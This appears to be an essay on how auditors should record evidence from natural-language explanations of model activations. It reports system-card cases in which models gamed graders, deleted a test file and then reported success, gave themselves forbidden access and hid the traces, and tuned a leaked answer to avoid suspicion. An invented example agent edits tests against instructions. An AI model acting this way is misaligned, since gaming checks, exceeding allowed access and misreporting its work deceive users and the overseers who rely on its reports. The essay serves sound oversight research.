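The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a macro script with a "No_macro_used" label. Anyone can confirm from the script that the label is false and that the program never uses the variable. Only the explanations, which called the label a "compliance marker", support the claim that the model had a grader in mind. Anthropic calls the variable an apparent attempt to fool automated checks. A reader might have reached that conclusion from the transcript alone, because a false label has few other uses. Anthropic says it did not test whether awareness of a grader affected the output.

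Another case in the card resembles the invented coding agent. Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. When its fix broke a different test, the model deleted that test's file, reasoning that "removing a file is different", and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. Explanations of about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader, and some described a worry about being penalised for deleting tests. A sparse autoencoder feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but Anthropic found no feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic was still inclined to trust the explanations because so many of them mentioned grading, and it suspected that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature.

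That may be right, but it means the sparse autoencoder could have confirmed the claim but not counted against it. The system prompt also told the model that most of its reward came from making the failing tests pass, and a verbalizer could have guessed from this that the model was thinking about a grader. A second auditor would want to know how often a reader who sees only the transcript makes the same guess.

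In a third case, an early version of Mythos Preview gave itself access it wasn't supposed to have and then removed the traces. The explanations described a "cleanup to avoid detection", and features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active. But in a code comment, the model gave a more innocent reason, that the removal would keep later file comparisons clean. The transcript shows that the model removed the traces, and the features are some evidence that it represented this as concealment, but neither shows which reason led to the removal. An auditor could have tested this by telling the model that nobody would compare the files. If the model removed the traces to keep comparisons clean, it should then have left them in place more often.

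Sometimes an audit hardly needs the explanations. For example, Mythos Preview accidentally found the answer to its task in database records it had been told not to read. It submitted that answer with a deliberately widened margin of error, and wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The explanations also described an attempt to avoid suspicion, but the record should cite the model's own words first, because a second auditor can check those words.

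For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic counted explanations instead of quoting them. It explained the activations at 50 random tokens in each of tens of thousands of reinforcement learning episodes. A Claude model classified each explanation by whether it reflected reasoning about a grader. About 5% of episodes contained an explanation that did, even though neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. A second classifier flagged the model as trying to game the grader in 0.5% of all episodes, including some with prompts that did mention grading.

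Anthropic warns that the 5% could be an underestimate, since 50 tokens are a small part of an episode, and says it is "not yet robustly confident" in the method. The figure could also be too high. If one flagged explanation is enough to flag an episode, one false alarm per thousand explanations would be enough to flag 4.9% of episodes (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049). Anthropic says early experiments gave it some confidence that the verbalizer wasn't inventing the grader, but it doesn't describe them, so a second auditor can't assess them.

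The card for Claude Mythos 5 includes a steering experiment, which the macro case lacked. Anthropic steered the model against grader awareness and found that this changed how it communicated in coding environments. This supports the claim that grader awareness affects the model's behaviour, but it does not support a claim about the model's motive in any one transcript.

In the audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had Claude group the investigating agent's findings into patterns, which people reviewed. In one pattern, the model represented the user as having approved an action when the user had not. In another, it seemed to have decided on a harmful action before it began reasoning about whether to take it. Each behaviour was rated from one to five for how informative the decoded state was about the model's motives. An explanation that would be very informative if true can still be false,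 so even a highly rated one needs to be tested.

### Three conditions as working rules

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for accepting an explanation as evidence: independence, reference and stakes. Each translates into a rule for the audit record.

An independent check must be able to refute the claim, and the verbalizer's training must not have been able to adapt to it. The reconstruction score doesn't qualify, because the verbalizer was trained to raise it. The auditor should write down a prediction, intervene on the model, and record the result even if the prediction fails. Šekrst and Geld treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so support for a claim depends on the proportion of its predictions that come true. The record therefore has to include failures, since without them three successes in three tests would look the same as three in eight.

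For a form of this check that takes little work, they suggest the edit-and-steer method used on the rabbit couplet. The auditor edits the clause about what a state does. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the clause, and the auditor marks it as unverified. If it does change, the auditor steers the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions. The entry should include the result of the control edit.

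The entry should also include the direction and strength of the steering. Anthropic steered Mythos Preview with a feature for unsafe code while the model was searching for login credentials it had not been given. Suppressing the feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered doing it. Strongly amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model began to refuse the task. An auditor who tried only one of these interventions could easily have misjudged what the feature does.

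The reference condition concerns what an explanation is about. If a state is active for prompts about Dallas, Houston and El Paso, it might stand for Texas, for those three cities or for large southern cities. Knowing that the state produced the explanation isn't enough to determine which. Šekrst and Geld therefore want separate fields for the words that identify an activation and the words that describe its role, so that readers can see which part the reconstruction score supports. An audit should also record claims about what an activation encodes separately from claims about motive.

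Under the stakes condition, claims need stronger evidence when a mistake would be more serious. For exploratory work, Šekrst and Geld think that separate fields and a stated error rate may be enough. In an audit, they want claims about a state's effects to pass an intervention check before entering the record, and they would mark untested claims as hypotheses. It is better to list untested claims separately, each with the test that could settle it, so that a second auditor can see how many there were. Some will stay on that list indefinitely because, as Šekrst and Geld point out, independent checks are often unavailable for hidden goals and strategic deception.

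The error rate, measured on claims about the prompt, belongs beside the hypotheses as a warning and not as a minimum.

### Choosing which tokens to explain

Suppose the coding agent's transcript has 40,000 tokens. At about 500 tokens per explanation, explaining every activation would take 20 million tokens of output.

Bazzani and Mossing reduce the cost by averaging. They scale each activation in a window of w tokens to length 1, average them and explain the result once:

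average = (1/w) · Σ h / ‖h‖

With w = 64, the transcript needs 625 explanations, or about 310,000 tokens of output. Bazzani and Mossing also trained an NLA partly on activations averaged over 4 to 256 tokens. It was better at finding secret words and injected concepts in wide windows than an NLA trained only on single tokens. Averaging still dilutes brief states, so the record should include the window width.

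An auditor who reads single activations has to choose which ones to read, and that choice affects what the results can show. Sampling tokens at random lets the auditor estimate how often a topic appears in the explanations. Reading at a fixed position, such as the start of each turn, makes transcripts easier to compare. Choosing passages because they look suspicious is the quickest way to find problems, but it can't show how common those problems are. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic added further selection by telling the agent to look for differences between the model's internal state and its words.

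An auditor could use probes, which take less compute than an NLA, to choose which activations the NLA should explain. During most of Mythos 5's later training, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript, had Claude filter the ones with the highest scores, and reviewed the most concerning by hand. But if a probe for deception picks the activations, an explanation that mentions deception is not fully independent confirmation, because both tools use the same activations. The auditor should also explain some activations that the probe did not flag and compare how often the explanations in each group mention deception.

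Selective reading does less harm if the auditor uses only part of the material to form a hypothesis, settles its exact wording, and then tests it on activations that nobody has read yet, preferably from new runs.

### The completed record

The record for the coding agent could start with the facts that apply to every entry. Like the rest of the example, these are invented:

- The target is the version of the model that the developer plans to release, and the NLA reads layer 40 of 60.
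- Before reading any explanations, the auditor chose the last ten tokens before the first file edit and sampled one explanation for each.
- Seven of the ten explanations mention a grader. One, from the final token, mentions hiding something.
- On twenty ordinary coding transcripts, 35% of the NLA's claims about themes and 70% of its claims about details were wrong.

For an activation oracle, the record would also need the exact wording of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about 10%.

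The entries below are for the explanation from the final token. The steering test replaced "the exit code" with "the written summary" in the explanation, and its control replaced "angry user" with "cheerful user".

| Claim | Check and result | Wording the evidence allows |
|---|---|---|
| The user asked for a fix without changing tests | The user's message contains the instruction | The user asked for a fix that left the tests alone |
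| The user is angry, as a claim about the message | Two readers out of three called the message impatient, and one called it angry | The message expresses impatience, perhaps anger |
| The user is angry, as a claim about the activation | None | Hypothesis: the model represents the user as angry. A probe could test this |
| A file edit comes next | In 30 runs from the same token, the agent edited a file 29 times and a test file 18 times | The agent was very likely to edit a file, and fairly likely to edit a test |
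| The model takes the exit code to be what is graded | Transcript-only readers mentioned grading in 2 of 10 answers. Adding "Nothing records the exit code of test runs" to the prompt cut test edits from 18 to 5 in 30 runs, and the control sentence left 17. Steering cut them to 9, and its control left 16 | Whether anything records the exit code affects how often the agent edits tests. There is some evidence that the activation represents the exit code as graded |
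| The model means to hide the change | The agent told the user about the edit in 15 of the 18 runs in which it changed a test. Telling it that the user would see every changed file left 17 test edits in 30 runs | Hypothesis, not supported by two tests: the model meant to hide an edit |

The entry about the exit code avoids the word "believes" because none of the tests distinguishes a belief from a simpler tendency to protect the exit code. It uses the phrase "some evidence" because the difference between the steering edit and its control (9 against 16) is slightly less than two standard errors. More runs would take little effort and could settle whether the difference is real.

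In three runs the agent changed a test and didn't tell the user, which is a problem whatever its motive was, so the last entry doesn't clear the agent. The auditor can report this as a finding about behaviour from the transcripts alone.

The record supports this summary: "The agent often edits tests against the user's instructions, and does so less often when the prompt says that nothing records the exit code. One explanation mentioned hiding a change, but two tests of this claim did not support it." Both claims in the summary "The NLA revealed that the model knew it was graded on the exit code and planned to conceal its edit" go beyond this evidence.

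### Errors a second auditor can look for

An auditor may conclude that a model was not being deceptive because no explanation mentioned deception. This finding is suspect if the record doesn't include how many tokens the auditor read or whether the tool can detect deception in a model known to be deceptive. A random sample of 50 tokens can easily miss a brief state, and the tool's explanations may also omit a state that is present, as they did right next to where Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test. It is accurate to write "None of 50 explanations at random tokens mentioned deception", but not "The model was not being deceptive".

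Auditors can also mistakenly quote a motive because the details around it were right. In the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" from the Mythos Preview audit, the transcript confirms the cleanup but not the reason for it. A second auditor can catch this error by setting aside the evidence for every other claim in the sentence and checking what evidence remains for the motive. If only the explanation itself remains, the motive is a hypothesis.

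Auditors can also count repeated readings as if they were independent. If n readings have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth about this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, ten explanations of neighbouring tokens provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones (10/8.2). Sampling ten explanations of one activation also adds little, because it evens out chance differences in wording but not a mistake that the verbalizer makes every time. The seven mentions of a grader in the coding agent's record are therefore closer to one lead than to seven. Anthropic regards a concept that recurs across several tokens as "solid evidence" that the activations represent it. That is reasonable if the verbalizer couldn't have inferred the concept from the prompt, but repetition still doesn't show what the concept does. A record that gives the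 number of explanations but not the number of separate runs or transcripts is probably treating correlated explanations as independent.

The most dramatic explanation out of hundreds is poor evidence. If one in 200 explanations of ordinary transcripts contains an alarming phrase by mistake, and these mistakes are independent, an auditor who reads 400 explanations will find at least one about 87% of the time (1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). A second auditor should be suspicious of a vivid quotation reported without the number of explanations read or how often similar phrases appear in explanations of ordinary transcripts. The risk of being misled grows when an agent searches thousands of explanations and passes on only the interesting ones. The auditor should keep the agent's instructions and every explanation it read, so that someone else can draw a random sample and see how typical the quoted one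 is.
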